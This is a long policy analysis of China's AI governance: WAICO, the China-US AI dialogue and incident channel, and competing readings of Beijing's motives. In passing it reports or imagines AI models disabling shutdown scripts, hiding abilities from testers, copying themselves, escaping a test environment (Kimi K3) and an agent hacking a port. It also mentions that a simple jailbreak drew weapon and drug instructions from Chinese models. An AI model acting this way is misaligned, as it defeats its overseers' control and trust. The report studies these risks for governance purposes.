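Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a way for China to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found similar organisations have not been very successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most because many countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to live under rules that others wrote. But she wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO was gaining support.

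Nine more countries have signed since the ceremony, which partly meets her test, but the membership has grown more in number than in variety. The eight that SESEC names include several that already have close relations with Beijing, and none is a leading developer of AI. The most surprising is probably Georgia, which, like Serbia, is formally a candidate to join the European Union.

In the same forum, Johanna Costigan doubts whether China would keep its word. She accepts that its offer carries weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. But she sees nothing in the documents to convince anyone that Beijing would put diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on models from the mainland.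 Xi praised this kind of cultural independence in Shanghai, but Costigan can't imagine Beijing supporting the project.

Guterres attended both the signing and the conference, and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Their support is good evidence that governments want a place in AI governance and that the UN's leadership did not see WAICO as a hostile rival. It is weaker evidence that WAICO will make AI safer, because these remarks were about participation and leadership. Signing also commits a government to very little until it has to ratify the agreement and pay.

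WAICO is in some tension with what China says about the UN. In 2025 the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, adopted a declaration that rejected duplication in global AI governance and called for the UN to remain at its centre. A year later those four countries helped to found WAICO as a separate organisation. China answers that WAICO supports the UN's work, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) emphasises that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

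Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the conference, believes the critics are right about China's intent and the supporters are right about the substance. WAICO may well be an attempt to set standards before the UN can agree on any, but its programme of training, computing and data closely matches what Guterres wants his fund to pay for. Graylin recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on testing. The agreement would allow this, so they could find out with little effort whether WAICO is as open as China says.

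Blablová suspects that people pay too much attention to WAICO's formal rules. For now she sees the organisation mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. If Chinese norms spread, she expects them to spread through the infrastructure and models that members install. For example, a ministry that adopts a Chinese model with its keyword filter also adopts part of China's content policy, regardless of what its government voted for in Shanghai.

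### Inspection, reporting and limits on dangerous systems

None of China's proposals would let outsiders inspect a laboratory, require a developer or government to report an incident, or set a level of ability at which work on a model must stop. The Action Plan comes closest to a reporting requirement by encouraging countries to share information about threats, and Zhang Jun came closest to proposing a limit when he asked companies to avoid technologies with serious consequences. Magliveras's account of the WAICO agreement includes no power of inspection and no specific safety duty for members.

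If a model at a laboratory in Hangzhou disabled its own shutdown script during a test, as some models have done, the laboratory might tell the Chinese regulator. Neither the laboratory nor the regulator would have to tell the UN panel, WAICO or a country where the model was about to go on sale.

China is not alone in this. Magliveras observes that the UN's initiatives can't produce binding law on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. He thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles of its own. Those principles would cover few of the most dangerous systems, because China is the only member with laboratories near the frontier and the leading American companies would remain outside the organisation. An inspection body under WAICO would consist largely of countries with little AI expertise, and they would be inspecting laboratories in China, which hosts the organisation.

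Some Chinese experts would go further than their government. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the IAEA and perhaps linked to the UN. At a session on advanced AI, speakers proposed that countries keep their own laws but agree on a shared vocabulary for incidents, a common report format and thresholds for urgent cases. This would fit the principle of different governance models and still warn other countries about incidents.

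Concordia AI reports that an expert committee of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference has also proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI, and Yao and his colleagues call for "clear red lines on security issues". But Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in China still mainly means security and control of information. He concludes that proposals about AI escaping control are unlikely to make progress there, and that countries are more likely to cooperate with China against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. TC260's third framework, published after his visit, gives some reason to think he is too pessimistic.

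Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested one, Kimi K3. Such tests show how a released model behaves, but not what happened during its training, which incidents the developer didn't disclose, or what unreleased models can do.

#### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

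China has made no publicly known response. Burnham's opening demand is almost the same as Xi's, and the two governments have had a channel for discussing it since their first official dialogue on AI in 2025. China belongs to the G20, so it could not complain that a group of Western allies had written the compact without it. It might still prefer the UN, since only five of the 37 WAICO countries on SESEC's list are G20 members in their own right: China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

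Disclosure and independent checks are likely to be harder to agree on than human oversight. TC260 already recommends independent checks within China. If the compact left all checks to each country's own regulators, China could sign it and change very little. China would take on a new obligation if it had to send incident reports to other governments or let foreign evaluators test a model before its release.

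## Human control in talks between China and the United States

In September 2026, China and the United States set up a regular dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, two months before Britain called on governments to disclose them. Chinese officials had also wanted the two countries to stop guarding against each other's technology and to discuss global rules, but the Trump administration has agreed to neither. China's government has rejected calls to slow AI down.

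### From Geneva to New York

The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials discussed AI's risks, its global governance and other shared concerns, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. Xi and Biden issued their statement on nuclear weapons six months later.

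Experts have met far more often than officials. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of an unofficial dialogue since October 2019. Such talks let scholars, scientists and retired officers explore ideas without committing their governments. The two institutions have also issued three reports on terminology, which are useful because Chinese has a single word for safety and security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that unofficial talks between the two countries have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

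Xiao worries that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. That risk is a good reason for rivals to talk even if they don't trust each other.

Official talks resumed only under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Some Chinese state media and commentators believed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

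Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York on 20 September for trade talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system there and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says the teams discussed it.

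Eight days later, China's Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent had set up the dialogue under the existing trade talks and had already held its first session, as Global Times reports in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement is practical because the two men meet regularly, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the trade talks broke down, the officials responsible for AI might stop speaking just when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

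### Two accounts of the White House summit

Before Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence (SI)", his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In his opening remarks, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI well and keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that Xi, unlike Trump, was open to setting limits.

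The Chinese wording differs from that of Xi's Shanghai speech, although the English phrase is the same. Li Yan (2026), in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, gives Xi's words as 始终受控于人, "always controlled by people", instead of the usual 人类, "humankind". The shorter wording is just as vague about which people have control. Xi was clearer about who is responsible. He assigned the responsibility to developers in 2023, to all countries in July, and now to China and the United States.

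The two governments published their results separately. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints.

| Subject | White House fact sheet, passage on SI | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Dialogue | A new SI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
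| Incidents | Both countries agreed to establish a channel | The same |
| Misuse | Not mentioned | Both leaders agreed to prevent misuse and abuse of AI together |
| Human control | Not mentioned | In Xi's opening remarks |

The accounts agree on the two practical results but differ on the language around them. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reports that a spokesperson said China attached importance to the US position and respected the phrase the Americans used. The spokesperson kept calling the technology artificial intelligence, as other Chinese officials have since.

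There was good reason to be careful with the word "superintelligence", which researchers normally reserve for systems far more capable than people. If the term also meant AI in general, it would be unclear whether an agreement about "SI incidents" covered a faulty chatbot or only a future system that nobody has built.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also told reporters more than the White House did. Global Times' *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship* reports Wang as saying that both presidents, in discussing AI, called for their countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Li Yan attributes the remark to Xi alone. It would be surprising if Trump had endorsed it, because American chip controls are a way of guarding against China.

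Sputnik's Chinese service, a Russian state outlet, reported that a foreign journalist asked the Foreign Ministry on 28 September whether China was changing its position. The journalist said China had favoured a broad multilateral approach that included ethical rules and human control, while the new mechanism looked like the narrower American idea of warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to talk to Washington. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also quotes him calling the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway". He didn't say whether the mechanism's design was more American than Chinese, but he made clear that China doesn't regard it as a substitute for the UN.

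### Brakes, but no slowdown

Trump's claim about China's position was partly right. Like Trump, who played down the need to slow AI, the Chinese Foreign Ministry didn't want a slowdown, and it had answered American warnings by criticising "fearmongering". In the weeks before the summit, the heads of two American developers had called for caution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

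But the ministry also wants safeguards. Wang Yi has spoken of embracing new things and opportunities, but also of fitting the brakes before setting off (装好刹车再上路). A driver with good brakes can travel fast, so the image suits a government that wants both safety measures and rapid progress. Applied strictly, it would also mean having safeguards against dangerous capabilities ready before release, which Chinese law doesn't appear to require.

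Beijing may also dislike the American warnings because of how the companies explain them. Amodei said that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead during a slowdown, which would create a "significant national security risk". Chinese officials could easily take this as an argument for holding China back as well.

Li Yan goes further than the ministry by raising the possibility that China and the United States might jointly control the pace of AI development (共同控制发展节奏). Li directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, and describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be safer if they slowed down but neither will do so alone. Chinese officials have not proposed joint control, but a scholar in Li's position would probably not have published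 the idea if the authorities considered it unacceptable.

### What November produced

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes that last phrase.

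This brought the American position closer to China's. The September fact sheet had no equivalent of Xi's sentence on human control, but now Bessent, Trump's chief negotiator on AI, was using similar words. He also gave the idea some practical content. If officials compare how they test models, they will have to discuss what a person in command needs to know and when they can intervene.

It isn't clear whether the dialogue held its November round as a separate meeting. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and there appears to be no public account of a session apart from the summit in Shenzhen two days later. Officials may have met alongside the summit or postponed the round without announcing it.

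Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and Bessent later reported an understanding that people should take part in military decisions. Trump told a press conference the next day that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, a Polish report. He may have meant the incident channel they had already agreed on in September.

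China and the United States differed more openly about global rules. Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (23 October 2026). Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China therefore has the United States as a partner in managing incidents between the two countries, but not in setting the global rules it wants.

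### How an incident channel could work

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent breaks into computers at a port in Ningbo. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably suspect the US military. If the channel worked, the company would tell an American official, who would explain to a Chinese counterpart what had happened and that nobody had ordered it. The official would also say whether the agent was still running and how to block it. The port could then disconnect the affected machines, and Beijing would have a reason not to retaliate.

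Some of this information would be hard to give. To explain how to block the agent, the Americans might have to reveal the software weakness it had used, which Chinese intelligence could then use against an American port. The assurance that nobody had ordered the attack would also be hard to believe, since a government that had ordered one could send the same message. The Chinese side would want evidence, such as the company's logs, which the company would want to keep secret.

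The governments haven't said which incidents would trigger a notice or what they would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents, and some threshold is necessary. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a British count of 306 cases of AI running out of control in July 2026. If officials reported every case, they would send about ten notices a day, and the recipients would soon stop reading them carefully.

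A threshold based on harm to the other country would cover the port but not a model that hid its abilities from testers in a laboratory, although other developers might learn more from the laboratory case. The channel also may not be only for AI that escapes control. Bessent has also mentioned the danger of terrorists or other non-state groups obtaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities, and in that case the AI would be doing what its user wanted.

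Wang Zhiyuan thinks the main unresolved issue is who has the right to define an incident. If Washington alone decided what counted as a serious threat to national security, it could demand explanations from China while keeping its own failures private. In his account, this is why Beijing insists on equal treatment.

He also describes a near miss that shows how difficult the definition could be. CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and that the chatbot wrongly reported the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the assessment and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter.

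Wang Zhiyuan suggests that this incident led to the channel, noting that the New York talks began two days after CNN's report. The timing is weak evidence, since the governments had agreed in May to hold a dialogue and neither has connected the two events. The incident is still a good test of whether the channel could help. The AI had made an ordinary factual error, and the danger came from people who believed it. A warning would have been most useful while the aircraft were in the air, but that is also when a military would have been least willing to send one. Afterwards, the Americans would have had to disclose an embarrassing mistake that China might never have discovered.

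A military hotline might suit such a case better. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but they haven't explained how the two channels would divide the work. The AI channel would be of little use in an emergency if nobody authorised to read its messages was on duty, and EconoTimes reports that no public statement identifies who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

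### Chips and copying

The negotiators kept chip export controls off the agenda in New York, which made agreement easier but left out the dispute that matters most to Beijing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the destinations for which exporters now need licences. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

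Trump held back from tougher limits before the trip, saying he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". The day after the summit, he suggested that exporting advanced chips had been destructive for the United States. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Chinese officials therefore have to discuss AI safety with Bessent while he also wants to limit their supply of chips.

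Americans also have reasons to distrust China. Shortly before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China responded to the accusation but still took part in the talks twelve days later. Both governments evidently thought they could discuss accidents without first settling the dispute over copying.

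These disputes could still limit what the two countries tell each other. A Chinese laboratory that reported a dangerous new ability in its model would also show Washington how advanced the model was, and American officials might respond with tighter chip controls. An American developer that shared detailed test results might worry about helping a competitor train its next model. The safest course for each side is to share general advice and withhold revealing details.

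American politics adds to the uncertainty. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* say that Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line officials in Washington, but that he is less able to keep his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Chinese officials have to consider whether the next administration would honour the channel, and whether it would use anything they had disclosed against China.

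### Talking, notifying, verifying and restraining

| Form of cooperation | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials exchange views on risks and benefits | Agreed, and begun in September |
| Notifying | Each side warns the other about serious incidents | Agreed in principle, without published rules |
| Verifying | Each side can check what the other reports | Not agreed |
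| Restraining | Each side gives up building or using certain systems | Not agreed for civilian AI |

Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods would still be dialogue rather than verification, because neither government could use it to examine the other's models. But it could help prepare for verification, since an inspector would need to understand how a Chinese laboratory tests for deception to judge whether it reports its results honestly.

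Sun Chenghao, another of the Tsinghua scholars, thinks problems with verification and mutual distrust will make agreements on nuclear and other strategic systems difficult for some time. He recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as shared ways to classify and assess AI risks. Li Yan is somewhat more ambitious, suggesting that the two countries set up a system for warnings and incident reports, and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. Red lines would restrain both countries, but Li doesn't say what they should prohibit or how either country would know that the other had crossed one.

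Notification could begin to build the trust that verification needs. Because the July break-in at Hugging Face is already public, American officials could practise by sending the Chinese side the kind of report on it that they would expect in return. China could do the same with an incident at one of its own laboratories. Each side could then compare the other's report with what it had learned independently and begin to judge how far to trust later reports.

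## Joint governance or domestic political control: the arguments tested

How far other governments can rely on China's promises and incident reports depends partly on why China wants AI under human control. Observers give three main answers. Some believe Beijing fears runaway AI much as other governments do and wants to work with them to manage the danger. Others think officials use the language of safety to protect the Party's hold on information and people. A third group thinks China is trying to win standing and customers for its technology. The claims behind each answer can be examined separately.

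| Reading | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Chinese officials describe a danger common to all states | The government acts at home as if it believed them | China offers commitments that others could join |
| Domestic control | China's binding rules mostly police content | Monitoring and early warning also extend surveillance | Defending each state's own model shields China's from criticism |
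| Competitive | Safety language wins China standing | It also wins markets, above all in developing countries | Advantage comes first when it conflicts with safety |

### The cooperative reading

The most direct defense of this reading is MIRI's collection of Chinese statements, last updated in October 2026. Besides Xi and the diplomats, it quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Some Chinese scholars agree. An article from Tsinghua CISS lists loss of control among the challenges that China and the United States share, and suggests they could see each other as "co-risk bearers".

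One objection is that official wording is so vague that foreigners read their own fears into it. In July, for example, MIRI introduced Xi's Shanghai remarks as a warning that AI could escape human control. In October it removed that interpretation and kept only his words.

Chinese companies' promises can mislead in the same way. In December 2024, 17 of them signed a pledge on AI safety, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it showed a surprising consensus with foreign developers about safeguards. Alex Colville replied in a July 2025 article for the China Media Project that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the national standard on generative AI, which lists violations of socialist values as its first risk. The companies may have had those violations in mind when they promised "safety".

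The best reply to both points is TC260's third framework, which MIRI added to its collection in October. A model that disables its own shutdown script has no plausible political meaning. The vagueness limits what we can conclude about Xi, but regulators have described the danger in terms a foreign engineer would recognise.

Ding and Anderson provide the newest evidence on conduct at home in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to attack computer systems before releasing them in the autumn of 2026, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. These steps followed a series of government signals about AI risks, including the draft export controls.

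But all of this is about misuse, and a model that refuses to write malicious code for a customer might still deceive its makers. Charles Li, an analyst quoted in the same article, thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets, which would give it a reason to restrict them even if it did not fear runaway AI. Weaker hacking skills also make it harder for an agent to break out of a test environment, which a supporter of the cooperative reading could cite, but neither Tencent nor Moonshot appears to have given this as a reason.

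*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before it releases a model. But that policy does not bind other developers such as Alibaba or Moonshot. The government has so far done more about misuse than about loss of control, on which it has mainly published advice and developed tests.

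China has also offered some commitments abroad, such as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the incident channel. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang objects that Beijing is often reluctant to endorse commitments when others convene the talks, citing the summits on military AI and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy.

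The convention is a weak example because China had no part in negotiating it. The United States also stayed out of the latest military declaration. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards. A government with that aim could refuse texts that others had written and still be sincerely concerned about the danger.

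It is harder to answer the objection that China has offered no limit on civilian AI and no way to verify one. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese state media called the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook". But Trump did not want a slowdown either. Since Washington has not offered Beijing a mutual limit, we do not know whether China would accept one.

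### The domestic control reading

The fullest published case for the domestic-control reading is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government set up. It argues that safety in China "serves the state rather than the individual". Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, likewise describes regime security as central to what Beijing means by AI safety.

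The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) and the Human Rights Foundation (HRF 2026) take similar positions. The Human Rights Foundation paid for ASPI's research and later recommended Wang's essay, while Colville reviewed ASPI's draft and has since joined its staff. These ties make the sources' agreement weaker evidence than their number suggests, but anyone can check part of their case by questioning the models.

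#### Do the binding rules mostly police content?

The national standard's 31 risks already support this claim. In 2024, a Fudan University laboratory and a state standards institute released a set of sample questions that shows how broadly testers may interpret those risks. According to Ryan and colleagues, the set lists questions about how to plan a peaceful demonstration, or how to criticise government policy without breaking the law, as violations of socialist values.

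Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model suggested some, but also listed government-sponsored initiatives.

ASPI's researchers also showed models about 200 pictures, most of them on sensitive subjects such as the 1989 and 2019 protests, and asked what each one meant. Chinese models refused or left out sensitive details more often than American ones. The Chinese models sometimes refused even when the researchers reached them through American servers, which suggests that developers had built part of the censorship into the models.

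Ryan and colleagues sometimes claim more than the standard supports. Their chart of the risks it lists shows violations of socialist values as the largest segment, but the standard lists more kinds of discrimination. They also say that China does not define safety as protecting users, though its rules include some real protections for privacy and children.

Foreign models avoid some political subjects too. ChatGPT moderated its answers in ASPI's test. HRIC cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some of them from outside China. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those involving more permissive ones. This shows that a model can avoid political subjects without a censor's order. But an American company can make its model answer more of these requests and keep selling it, while a Chinese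 company that did the same could lose the right to offer its model at home.

A better objection is that chatbots spread before agents did, so regulators naturally wrote rules on speech first and may add rules on evasion later. This explains a good deal, but TC260 had listed loss of control as a risk by September 2024, and the national standard that came out the following March still included no test for it. The drafters had been working on the standard since at least February 2024, so they may have been too far along to add one. That explanation will not apply to the compulsory standard for agents.

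#### Does safety monitoring extend surveillance?

ASPI documents extensive use of AI to watch people. The government is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages so it can monitor what their speakers say. Courts, police and prisons are also adopting AI. The State Council's "AI plus" plan promotes AI for social management and calls for Party leadership throughout.

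But this evidence shows that the state uses AI for surveillance, not that it uses AI safety measures for surveillance. An engineer who checks whether an agent copies its own files is monitoring a machine rather than a person. None of these writers gives an example of officials using a loss-of-control safeguard to find a dissident.

They could still reply that the same records would serve both purposes. A log detailed enough to show why an agent sent a message would also show who requested the message, who it was for, and what it was about. In many countries a judge or a newspaper might stop the police from searching such logs for critics. Wang describes how little such protection exists in China. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a proposed national online identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The danger of misuse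 is real, although evidence that it has happened is missing.

#### Does the diplomacy shield China from criticism?

Wang focuses on what Chinese proposals omit. The 2025 Action Plan supports privacy and data security but doesn't address freedom of expression or access to information. If other countries accept that each state may govern AI in its own way, they will find it harder to object when China's models withhold information about the events of 1989. Wang also cites an action plan between China and African states in which the African side promised to support China on its "core interests", so cooperation on technology can come with promises of political loyalty.

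Defending sovereignty need not be a cover for censorship. Many governments want to write their own AI laws for ordinary reasons, and the Trump administration also rejects global rules. An agreement on runaway AI would not need to mention free speech, any more than a missile treaty does. But a government can also invoke sovereignty to refuse inspection by foreign testers, so people who care only about loss of control still have reason to worry about how far China takes the principle.

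### The competitive reading

Colville argues in a late 2025 essay for the China Media Project that the world should expect "China first, not safety first". He cites an official expert commentary that said the second AI Safety Governance Framework would help gain international trust and lay the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally. This motive is rarely stated so openly. Xiaomeng Lu makes a milder argument in the DigiChina forum, that China's leaders have most reason to show they share foreign concerns in markets that matter for global competition.

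Other countries also define AI risk in ways that serve their interests. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Tsinghua researcher Dong (2025) argues that defining AI risk has become a contest. In her account, American talk of existential danger from frontier models makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics builds on Europe's experience as a regulator, and China's description of safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. A risk can be real even when a country benefits from defining it a certain way, and Dong says that countries still need solid research and practical safeguards however they define the danger.

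A seller who wants a reputation for safety also has some reason to make safe products, but only if buyers can tell which products are safe. Colville used a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to get DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. These models were already popular abroad, so their weak safeguards had evidently not deterred many customers.

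The claim about markets is the weakest part of this reading. Wang reports that in February 2026 Chinese models processed more than half of the world's tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use. That was five months before Xi's Shanghai speech and the founding of WAICO. Low prices and open weights explain it well, and she also mentions that Chinese companies often sell AI along with telecoms networks and data centres. Safety language may matter more to a government choosing a system for its hospitals or tax office than to a programmer comparing prices, but little published evidence shows that it has won such contracts.

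When Chinese models spread, their political limits can spread with them. Wang cites a case from the China Media Project in which a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model repeated Beijing's preferred narratives and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The competitive and domestic control readings can both be true here, since a company may sell a product and export its government's censorship at the same time.

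Colville's last claim is that safety loses when it conflicts with national strategy. His main example was open-weight models. He argued that Beijing knew the danger of releasing powerful weights but could not reverse course because it had promised the world open-source cooperation. That prediction was too strong, since a year later Alibaba withheld its newest Qwen weights and the government proposed controls that would require at least an automatic licence for some new releases.

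However, Alibaba may have been protecting the public, its revenue or both, so its decision also fits the competitive reading. Kendra Schaefer pointed out in July that frontier models cost so much to train that Chinese companies would be increasingly tempted to sell closed ones.

### Two imagined models

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds two models. The evasive model gives only approved political answers, but it hides its abilities from testers, disables its shutdown script and copies itself to other servers. The outspoken model does what its users ask, stops when they tell it to, and will explain the June 1989 crackdown on protesters in Beijing to anyone.

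| Stage | The evasive model | The outspoken model |
|---|---|---|
| Training and use inside the company | No filing required | No filing required |
| Launch to the public in China | Could pass, because no binding rule appears to require a test for evasion | Would fail the test on questions it must refuse |
| After launch | Officials could act once they learned of an incident | Officials could order the company to correct or close it |
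| Export, under the draft rules | Banned if it is good enough at escaping test environments or copying itself | No ban because of its political answers, though a large model would need a licence |

Current rules would stop the outspoken model but probably not the one that disables its shutdown script. Officials would very likely refuse to let that model launch if they knew about the behaviour, but nothing requires the company to look for it.

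Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft export controls' proposed ban on AI with powerful cyber capabilities covers high success rates in escaping test environments and in self-replication. The ministries have therefore thought about this kind of behaviour. But adopting the draft without changing other rules would make the result stranger, because the company could then offer the evasive model only in China and the outspoken model only abroad.

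Moonshot's Kimi K3 already shows both traits of the evasive model to some degree. When HRIC asked it to evaluate Xi or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, it avoided the question and suggested changing the topic, though it readily evaluated Donald Trump. It also exploited a loophole to get past the restrictions of a British test environment. Kimi K3 is far less alarming than the imagined model, since it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Still, a model can satisfy a political censor without being fully under its testers' control.

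The comparison supports the domestic control reading of the rules now in force. It is weaker evidence of what officials want, because forbidden answers are much easier to test for than deception.

American federal policy would not reliably stop the evasive model either. GCSP describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing. The main difference is that China already has a compulsory approval system to which it could add a test for evasion.

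### Why mixed motives need not prevent an agreement

A treaty can work even if its members signed for selfish reasons, as long as each gains more by keeping it than by breaking it and can tell whether the others are keeping it.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They did so partly because their citizens were frightened of radioactive fallout and partly to make it harder for other countries to build the bomb. China, which was about to test its first bomb, called the treaty a fraud that protected a monopoly. The Chinese government was partly right about the motives, but the three countries did stop testing in the atmosphere, and people everywhere breathed in less fallout as a result.

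The treaty lasted largely because outsiders could detect a violation. Aircraft could collect radioactive dust from an atmospheric explosion without entering the country that set it off. The negotiators left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they couldn't agree on inspections.

The 1972 convention against biological weapons shows what can happen without such checks. It gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, in laboratories whose equipment could also be used for medicine.

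AI has features of both cases. Outsiders can test a released model, much as aircraft could sample fallout, but they can't watch its training. The same data centre can also train a harmless model or a dangerous one. An agreement about how released models behave would therefore be easier to check than one about research inside laboratories.

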